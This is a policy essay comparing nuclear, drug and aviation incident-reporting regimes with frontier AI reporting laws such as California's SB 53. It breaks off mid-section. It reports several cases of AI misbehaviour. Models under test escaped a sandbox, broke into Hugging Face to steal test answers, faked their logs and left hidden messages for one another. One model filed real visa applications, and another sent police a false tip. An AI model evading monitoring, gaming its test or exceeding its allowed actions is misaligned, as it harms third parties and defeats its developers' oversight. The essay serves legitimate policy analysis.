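# How nuclear, drug and aviation reports trigger regulators, and whether frontier AI reporting can

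## Reports, regulators and the steps between them

Occurrence reporting means telling an authority about a specific event or condition, either because a written criterion requires it or through a voluntary scheme. Nuclear plant operators, drug manufacturers and airlines have been required to report for decades. Their regulators have used the reports to order inspections, rewrite drug labels, take medicines off the market and ground aircraft. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have begun to impose similar duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models.

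Writers on AI policy often draw on older industries. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine of them, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and certain life-science research as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists among the benefits of reporting that regulators can learn of new kinds of harm without specifying them in advance, and that companies bear a burden only when something goes wrong. The first benefit depends on what the recipient does with the report.

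### Disclosure and report

A company can report a bad event to the public or to an authority. Public disclosure works through its readers' responses. Customers may leave, investors may sell, and a competitor may find the same fault in its own product. US securities rules rely on investors to respond. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026.

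A report to a regulator reaches a handful of officials, and nothing happens unless at least one of them has to decide what to do with it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Customers and investors normally won't see it, so any effect has to come through those officials.

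The secrecy exists partly because reports can contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and partly because candour carries a legal risk. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. But a confidential regime loses the pressure that readers exert, so it needs a stronger official response to compensate.

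Most systems combine public disclosure with reports to government. New York's RAISE Act requires companies to publish safety frameworks and pre-release transparency reports on their websites and to send incident reports to a state office. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports and publishes a quarterly list of the risks it is looking into. A company can also report the same event to both the public and the government. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic publicly disclosed that a model under test, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic had also reported the episode to the government.

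### Triggered actions

Whether a report mattered depends on what the regulator did because of it. A triggered action is a decision that the regulator would not have taken when it did without the report. If an agency would have inspected a factory next year but inspects it this month because of a report, the inspection is a triggered action.

The test is hard to apply because a regulator rarely has only one source of information. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* describes a quarterly list of risks that staff identified "wholly or in part" from the agency's database of reports, which leaves open how much the reports contributed in any one case. The order of events is also weak evidence that a report caused a regulator to act. Within days of the visa disclosure, a White House task force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents, and three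 federal agencies published guidance on responding to them. The agencies had probably started work on the guidance before the disclosure, since three agencies seldom draft a joint document in a week, although Hoefer presents these events as one story.

Many reports describe an event and enter a database without triggering any action. Hoefer argues that a body of reports can still show which control failures recur, give insurers and standards bodies evidence about precautions, and help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones. Wei and Heim sort a recipient's possible responses to a report into information sharing, information disclosure, audit and regulatory action. A regime can do a lot of information sharing and disclosure without ever constraining the company that filed the report.

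### The steps from event to action

There are six steps between an event and the action it triggers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, describes most of them in a staff instruction, *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019). The instruction predates the overhaul of NRC rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025, so details may have changed, but the order of the steps is clear.

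1. An event meets a written reporting criterion. For a US nuclear plant the list stands in a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.73. A voluntary scheme loosens this step and takes in events below any mandatory line, especially near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

2. The report reaches the authority by a deadline. California allows 15 days for most AI incidents, and New York will allow 72 hours.

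3. Someone screens it. At the NRC a standing team called the Clearinghouse meets regularly to sort incoming reports into two levels. Level 1 items go by summary e-mail to staff with an interest in the subject. Level 2 items go forward for evaluation. The team's target is to screen and distribute more than 90% of items within ten days and all of them within thirty. Where a plant has not yet found the cause of an event, the team marks the report "continue to follow" and screens it again when the analysis arrives.

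4. Staff judge how serious the event was, or whether it belongs to a pattern. The NRC uses calculation where it can: one ground for Level 2 is a probability of at least one in a million that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what failed. Other grounds are matters of judgement, such as a failure of a kind nobody has seen before or a run of similar events at different plants.

5. A rule or a legal power links that judgement to an action. Sometimes written rules require a particular step once a report meets a stated test, which makes it a fixed response. More often officials choose. Under the NRC instruction an "issue manager" investigates and recommends, and a branch chief decides whether to adopt the recommendation. The choices run from a notice to colleagues up to a binding order. A manager who recommends doing nothing has to record the basis for it.

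6. The regulator checks that the fix has worked and shares the lesson with everyone who runs similar equipment.

Because step 5 requires a named person to justify inaction, even a report that changes nothing leaves reasons that a later reviewer can dispute. If nobody screens a report, the only record is its filing date.

For AI, the later steps are less developed. Wei and Heim find that the field has no agreed way to classify or investigate incidents and no settled process for judging whether a fix has worked. A legislature can quickly write steps 1 and 2 into a statute, but steps 3 and 4 need trained people and a shared idea of what counts as serious, which took nuclear and drug regulators decades to develop.

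### Three established regimes

*Nuclear power.* The main written report that US reactor operators file is the licensee event report (LER), which they send to the NRC after an event on the regulation's list. More urgent events also require a prompt notification. The country's more than ninety operating reactors have filed at most a few hundred LERs a year in recent years, few enough for staff to look at every one. The NRC's strongest action is an order, which can change the terms of a plant's licence or shut the plant down. Short of an order, it can demand written answers from every plant that might share a problem.

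*Drugs, vaccines and devices.* An adverse event report describes harm that occurred after someone used a product, whether or not the product caused it. Manufacturers must file these reports, while doctors and patients can choose to. Each year there are roughly two million reports on drugs and biological products, a similar number on medical devices and, in an ordinary year, tens of thousands on vaccines. In March 2026 the FDA moved its drug reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it is building to hold reports on all the products it regulates. Staff search the drug reports for signals, which are pieces of information, often patterns, suggesting that a product may cause harm and should be investigated. The FDA stresses that including a product on its quarterly list of signals does not mean it has found that the product caused harm. An evaluation may lead to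 no action, a new label, a restricted programme of use or a request for more data. The strongest outcome for a drug is suspension or withdrawal from the market. For a device, the FDA can order a recall.

*Aviation.* In the United States, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and manufacturers must report dangerous defects in their designs. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also report voluntarily to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA so that reports go to a body that cannot punish anyone. That system has received over two million reports since 1975, Wei and Heim note, or more than 40,000 a year. EU law requires individual pilots and controllers to report, as well as companies. Most of their reports go first to a national authority and then into a shared European database, which probably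 receives some hundreds of thousands a year. The strongest regulatory tool in both the US and the EU is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, restrict or ground every aircraft or part of a given design. The FAA issues directives for aircraft on the US register, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them for aircraft on member states' registers.

A regulator that receives a few hundred reports from trained operators can assess how close each event came to disaster. When there are millions of reports of uneven quality, many of them about coincidences, it is more useful to check whether one product appears more often than expected. Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, and very many users, like medicines, so it is not obvious in advance which kind of analysis its regulators will need to do.

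### The laws on frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a computing threshold set in law. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state laws require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident".

California acted first among the states. Its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (AGORA legislation database, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the law has been in force since January 2026. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*), under a new office within the Department of Financial Services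 that opened its registration portal in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also starts at the beginning of 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes it as similar to California's law, with independent compliance audits added.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical or hiring decisions, and sends reports to national authorities. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The EU text is unusually complete on paper. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey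 that excludes the United States and China, lists only three provisions that set both a reporting period and a penalty for failing to report, and two of them are from the EU.

Wei and Heim also count mandates in China and South Korea as of November 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is wrong that no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI-specific reports as of May 2026, because California's reporting requirement was by then in its fifth month.

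The United States has no general federal statute on the subject. CNA's explainer found none in September 2026, and the position had not changed by early December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills under consideration. A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in committee in late November. Federal guidance issued in October 2026 opens channels for reporting "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, but compliance is voluntary. House Democrats have asked five companies to report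 safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, but no statute requires the companies to comply. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects many of the federal proposals to wait until after the 2028 election and the state laws to set the baseline until then.

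## What has to be reported, and how soon

Regulators can screen and evaluate only the reports they receive, so the reporting criterion, the written test for whether an operator must report an event, limits everything they do afterwards. Criteria come in three kinds. A harm criterion covers events that have injured people or damaged property. A condition criterion covers a dangerous situation that somebody has found, even if it has had no consequences. A departure criterion covers equipment, people or products that behaved differently from what the operator or the regulator expected, even if no harm resulted.

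Nuclear and aviation rules rely mainly on conditions and departures to trigger reports, and the drug rule combines harm with departure. The state AI laws rely mostly on harm, but they contain one category that does not require it, which an event in July 2026 tested.

### Drugs: serious and unexpected

Under 21 CFR 314.80, a company that holds a drug approval must report any adverse event that is both serious and unexpected to the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning of it. An event is serious if it caused death, threatened life, put someone in hospital or kept them there longer, left a significant disability or caused a birth defect. Other important medical events count if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

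An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific version. In the regulation's example, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis. The company must also investigate each of these events and send a follow-up within 15 days of learning anything new.

Everything else goes into periodic reports, which the company files every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. The label is thus a public record of the harms the company and the FDA already know about, and only harms missing from it can require a 15-day report. The weakness is that a known harm can become much more common without triggering one. The FDA used to require urgent reports of such increases but dropped the requirement in 1997, after finding that the reports did little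 to reveal safety problems.

### Nuclear plants: lost safety functions and unanalysed conditions

Under 10 CFR 50.73 (*Licensee event report system*), a nuclear plant has 60 days after discovering a listed event to file a licensee event report (LER). No item on the list depends on deaths, injuries or cost.

Several reportable events are departures from normal operation. A plant must report if its Technical Specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence, forced it to shut down, or if it operated in a way they prohibit. It must also report when a listed safety system, such as emergency core cooling or the emergency diesel generators, activates outside a planned test, even if the system works perfectly.

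Other items are conditions. The most important covers any event that "could have prevented" a system from doing one of four jobs: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. This wording means plants must report a large class of near misses. A related item covers a single cause that disables two independent trains, the duplicate sets of equipment that plants install so that one can fail safely.

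The reporting requirement closest to a harm criterion covers radioactive releases. A plant must report a release if the concentration in an area open to the public, averaged over an hour, exceeds 20 times the permitted level, even if nobody breathed the air or drank the water.

Exemptions keep the number of reports manageable. A plant doesn't have to report the failure of one component under the lost-function item if redundant equipment in the same system was available, or a late equipment test if the equipment then passed. But it can't omit an event just because the part that started it was minor, since the duty applies "regardless of the significance" of that part.

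A nuclear plant's operator must report if the plant was in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded plant safety", a requirement with no obvious counterpart in drug or aviation law. Engineers calculate in advance that a plant will survive a defined set of accidents. If operators find the plant in a state that those calculations don't cover, the gap in knowledge is part of the reason to report. The NRC was still clarifying its guidance on this criterion more than forty years after it first published the rule (LaFlamme, 2024, *NUREG-1022, Rev. 3 Supplement 2*).

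A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.72, requires telephone calls. A plant must call the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours for other listed events, depending on the event. According to NRC training material, the reporting rules are meant to help with emergency response and to feed operating experience back into the plants. The call serves the first purpose and the LER mostly serves the second, which is why a plant can have hours to call but two months to submit the LER. Cyber attacks have their own rule, which, according to the text hosted by FindLaw, requires a plant to notify the NRC within one hour of discovering an attack that impaired safety, security or emergency functions.

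### Whether the NRC has changed its criteria

As of July 2026, the written criteria in 10 CFR 50.73 had not changed since a 2007 amendment. The NRC's new rule for advanced reactors, 10 CFR Part 53, repeats the LER duty almost word for word, keeping the 60-day deadline and most of the list of reportable events.

The telephone rule is more likely to shrink. In 2021 the NRC took comments on ending the requirement to call about nonemergency events, and the Federal Register (2021) records that industry commenters expected no harm from the change. They said they learned from LERs, inspection reports and an industry database, and seldom from the calls. Because these companies have to make the calls, their comments are good evidence of what they read but weak evidence of how useful the calls are to the NRC. In June 2024 Furstenau (2024), then the agency's acting executive director for operations,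 asked the commissioners in *Proposed Rule* to approve a draft that would eliminate some of the criteria.

Under that draft, as described in the presentation *NRC's 50.72 Proposed Rule*, plants would no longer have to call about an event that could have prevented a safety function, emergency cooling water entering the reactor system, or a loss of emergency preparedness equipment. They would still have to call about a reactor trip or a shutdown required by the Technical Specifications, and the criteria for degraded and unanalysed conditions would stay, with new guidance. Because the draft concerned only the calls, a lost safety function would still need a licensee event report (LER), but the NRC could learn of it after two months instead of eight hours.

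President Trump's executive order of May 2025 then overtook this slow process. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists ten changes that the NRC proposed in September 2026 to carry out the order, including updating the requirements for reporting nonemergency events, revising the rules on reporting defects, and reducing routine reporting and record-keeping. The order required final rules by 23 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the NRC met that deadline for this proposal. In October the agency still called a different rule, on licence applicants' use of government test data, the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

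### Aviation: lists of failures

Under 14 CFR 21.3, a US aircraft manufacturer must report a failure, malfunction or defect in its product that has led to any of 13 listed occurrences, including fires caused by equipment failure, engine failure, toxic gas in the cabin, and the loss of more than one hydraulic or electrical generating system in one flight. If a product has already left the factory, the manufacturer must also report any defect that could lead to one of these occurrences. It must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure has occurred.

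Airlines report under 14 CFR 121.703, which has a longer list of more routine failures, including false fire warnings and defective evacuation equipment. An airline must report the failures from each 24-hour period within the following 96 hours. A catch-all clause covers failures the regulator did not foresee by also requiring airlines to report any other failure that, in their opinion, has endangered or may endanger safe operation.

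EU Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. Reporting is compulsory for occurrences that may represent a significant risk and that fall within set categories, covering flight operations, technical condition and maintenance, air navigation, and aerodromes. A 2015 implementing regulation gives examples for these categories, such as runway incursions, tail strikes and take-offs with the wrong flap setting. A pilot, controller or mechanic has 72 hours from becoming aware of the event to report it, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority, and must also analyse the event. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days and final results, in principle, within three months.

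### The four categories of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI. A developer must report four things:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury.
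2. Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

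"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

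The first three categories are harm criteria, so they omit a theft of model weights in which nobody is hurt, even though the thief could use the model for years. They also omit a runaway model that does only financial damage below the billion-dollar line. The fourth category mixes condition and departure, and is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the subject, said at a hearing in August 2026 that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed.

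The report also requires little detail. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report. An LER, by contrast, must give the cause and effect of each failure where known, how it was discovered, an assessment of the safety consequences, planned corrective action, and earlier similar events at the plant. The NRC can also require more information in writing.

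The EU set a lower bar. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm counts even if the model led to it only indirectly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that companies can use to show they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting these harms and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the escape or theft of model weights.

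The US federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident by an AI agent's uninstructed actions, which may breach limits on its task or safeguards for human oversight. Hoefer stresses that these actions count whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. An event falls outside the definition if an outsider caused the behaviour, for example by planting hidden instructions in text that the agent read. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions are much closer to the nuclear list than anything in state law is.

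### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. They had instructions to hack, but only within the test. About 700 agents took part, according to a later investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

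Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. By then SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. The first three categories did not apply because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe had occurred. The fourth applies only if all of its elements are present.

*Deceptive techniques against the developer.* The models had circumvented restrictions that OpenAI placed on them and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that this might be deception, but might equally be a system using every available means to solve its task. Public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation, published in late August, supplied some evidence that they had. According to Mission Local's summary, agents left secret messages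 for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs directly undermines monitoring, so this element now looks satisfied.

A model's deception of its developer is reportable only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". Arnold and Llerena take "this behavior" to mean the deception itself, so the exclusion would not cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking within a closed environment. Press accounts treated the exclusion as the obstacle to reporting; KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The narrower reading fits the text better. If every evaluation counted, a model could deceive its developer throughout testing without creating any duty to report, and the statute's question about internal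 use would matter much less.

A *materially increased catastrophic risk* is the hardest element to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that the break-in, with little financial loss and no injuries, fell far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They also point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk, so a general increase can't be enough.

There is also a case for reporting. Two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evasion of the developer's control, did occur. The category also depends on what an event *demonstrates* about risk, so the small loss does not settle whether this one qualifies. A group of agents that can leave a sandbox and enter another company's systems might do far more damage at a hospital or a power company. But the statute provides no baseline for the comparison and no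 measure of "materially", so a company could in good faith decide not to report.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't identify which element was missing. Snow's conclusion was defensible on the evidence public at the time, but about two weeks later METR published its findings on secret messages and falsified logs. Since then, his conclusion has depended almost entirely on the catastrophic-risk element not being met.

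Arnold and Llerena's deeper complaint is that SB 53 requires a company to reach conclusions before it has a duty to report, when the report is supposed to start the investigation that would support them. Someone must investigate an incident to know whether it involved deception or showed that catastrophe had become more likely. The nuclear rule has a version of the same problem, because a plant must judge whether an unanalysed condition "significantly" degraded safety. But the rule also lists events that need no such judgement, such as a reactor trip.

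The break-in would easily have met other reporting criteria. It fits the federal definition of a control incident, although the guidance appeared three months too late and is voluntary. It also fits the EU Code's entry for serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed the Code. It is less certain that the EU duty applied, because the AI Act governs models placed on the European market and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

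In August, OpenAI itself proposed widening SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI meant conduct that could get past an outside party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident but not a model that escaped its sandbox without affecting anyone else, which the federal definition includes.

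The request arrived in the last days of the legislative session, and no amendment appears to have followed. In September, after the session had closed, Mission Local still described such incidents as outside the law, and the governor's office told it that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Without a new bill, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer could then choose to comply with the federal standard instead, and would violate state law if it breached that standard. The October guidance might qualify, but its broader definition would bind only companies that opted in.

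### If nuclear plants reported only catastrophes

US nuclear plants filed about 165 licensee event reports (LERs) under 10 CFR 50.73 in 2024. If the rule had required a report only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage, they would almost certainly have filed none.

The NRC's list *Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* includes two events from different plants. In October 2024, the Callaway plant in Missouri reported that one train of its control room air conditioning had been out of service at the same time as the emergency diesel generator for the opposite train. In November, the FitzPatrick plant in New York reported that a trip in the equipment monitoring power to its reactor protection system had caused the containment to isolate, closing off the building around the reactor. Neither event was close to a disaster, but each gives the NRC and other operators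 a specific combination of failures to check for.

The altered rule would have been hard to apply even to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in American commercial nuclear power. The accident killed nobody at the time. The clean-up cost about a billion dollars, but it lasted until 1993, so the operator could not have known the final cost within 60 days.

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI laws because it leaves out their fourth category. A nuclear equivalent would cover events showing that a major accident had become materially more likely, and a few of the 165 might have qualified. But the NRC identifies those events by analysing the LERs. Under the altered rule, each plant would have had to do that analysis itself and then decide whether the result required it to report.

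The broad criterion also takes fairly little work to meet. The NRC has for years estimated on its LER form that each report takes 80 hours. At that rate, 165 reports take 13,200 hours, equivalent to between six and seven people working full time across the whole industry.

### Deadlines and the three clocks

The deadlines range from one hour to 60 days, but they don't all count from the same moment.

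| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72 (US nuclear, telephone) | Declaring an emergency, or the occurrence of a listed event | 1 hour for an emergency; 4 or 8 hours for most other events |
| 10 CFR 50.73 (US nuclear, written) | Discovery of the event | 60 days |
| 21 CFR 314.80 (US drugs) | Company first receives the information | 15 calendar days |
| 14 CFR 21.3 (US aircraft manufacturers) | Manufacturer determines that a reportable failure occurred | 24 hours |
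| 14 CFR 121.703 (US airlines) | End of the 24-hour period that the report covers | 96 hours |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 (aviation) | Individual becomes aware; then organisation becomes aware | 72 hours each |
| California SB 53 | Discovery of the critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Company determines that an incident occurred, in the governor's office's summary | 72 hours |
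| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

The EU Code also requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. New York and California define a reportable incident identically, so from January a developer subject to both laws will in practice have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

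A reporting deadline is weaker if it starts only when the company determines that an event is reportable. A manufacturer that spends three months deciding whether a defect is reportable has not missed its 24-hour deadline. Under a similar rule, neither would an AI company that was still debating whether its model's behaviour amounted to deception. The drug rule is stricter in this respect, because its 15 days start when the company receives the information, whatever the company concludes about it.

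These deadlines all limit only the time between detecting an event and reporting it, not the time before detection or the wait until the affected party is told. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of it before Anthropic knew about the tip. The tip caused no injury, so it was not a critical safety incident. If it had been one, Anthropic could have reported it on time under California's 15-day rule even though the police had held a false tip for more than two months.

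Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of the cause to 20 July. OpenAI went public a day after that discovery. How long the discovery took depends on where one starts counting, because Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May.

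Nuclear rules limit how long a plant can take to detect a problem as well as how long it can take to report one. A plant must be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that conditions have crossed a set threshold. The Technical Specifications require regular tests of safety equipment, which reveal hidden failures. A plant that finds an old failure must still report it if it happened within the previous three years. The LER must include dates and the method of discovery, so a reader can work out how long the problem went unnoticed. California requires the date of an AI incident but not the date the developer discovered it, so officials may be unable to tell from a report whether the company met the 15-day deadline.

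The rules on telling affected parties differ as much. A nuclear plant that declares an emergency must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes, and it calls them before the NRC because people nearby may have to evacuate. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The same section sets no deadline for telling a company that a model has entered its systems. California's data-breach law requires disclosure, as KQED notes, but it places the duty on the company that was hacked.

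## Why reports get filed, and who checks them

Criteria and deadlines have no effect if a company doesn't report. Filing a report can bring an inspection, a lawsuit or an expensive redesign, and for a pilot or mechanic it can amount to a confession. Someone deciding whether to file is in effect comparing the loss from reporting, R, with the loss from being found out after staying silent, C, multiplied by the probability of being found out, p. Reporting brings the smaller expected loss when R is less than p × C.

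A legal penalty for failing to report gives people a stronger reason to file, and protection from punishment makes filing less risky. People also have more reason to file when somebody else is likely to report the event first, because their own failure to report is then more likely to be discovered. The force of a penalty depends on that chance of discovery, so even a heavy fine has little effect where no outsider can see what happened.

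The penalties vary a good deal. The FDA may withdraw approval of a drug if its maker doesn't file the required reports. AI developers face fines, which deter a company only if it thinks it might be caught. California can fine a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

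### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in northern Virginia. All 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and gone down to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

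NASA's histories differ on whether the FAA was notified of the United event. *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) states that it was, while the *ASRS Program Briefing* states that the information stayed within the company. Either way, accident investigators found that the FAA had known for several years that air traffic terminology was causing confusion.

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised to waive some penalties, but the programme failed. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, most aviation organisations opposed it, partly because people who had contributed to an earlier FAA study of near mid-air collisions believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Pilots were also reluctant to describe their own errors to the agency that could suspend their licences.

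So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA helps to fund it and grants the immunity. The federal rule that protects the reports specifically covers those sent to NASA. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, says this wording helped to build trust. NASA also bars ASRS analysts and managers from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline.

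#### The limited immunity

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, a lawyer who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" limits what the FAA may do with a report. Under 14 CFR 91.25, the agency may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. "Transactional immunity" protects the person from punishment for the act itself, even if the FAA learns of it in another way.

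The transactional part is narrow. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that a person broke a rule, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend a certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the previous five years.
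4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Because the FAA can record a violation without punishing it, a pilot who benefits from the waiver may not qualify again for five years. The waiver also helps only if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft enter restricted airspace on radar, so a pilot who is certain that nobody noticed has little to gain from it.

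Under the original, much broader waiver, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending what he called "blanket immunity". According to Eisenbraun, the FAA thought the waiver kept it from enforcing its rules properly. Pilots' organisations objected strongly, and the present terms were a compromise. Reynard believed that keeping the broad version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He thought a system like ASRS could conceivably start without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential.

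The later figures are consistent with that. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first, 2,568 in March 1996 and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. The growth has other causes too, including online filing and airlines that forward reports from their own schemes. People kept reporting under the narrower waiver, but the figures don't measure how many would report with no waiver.

#### How NASA removes names

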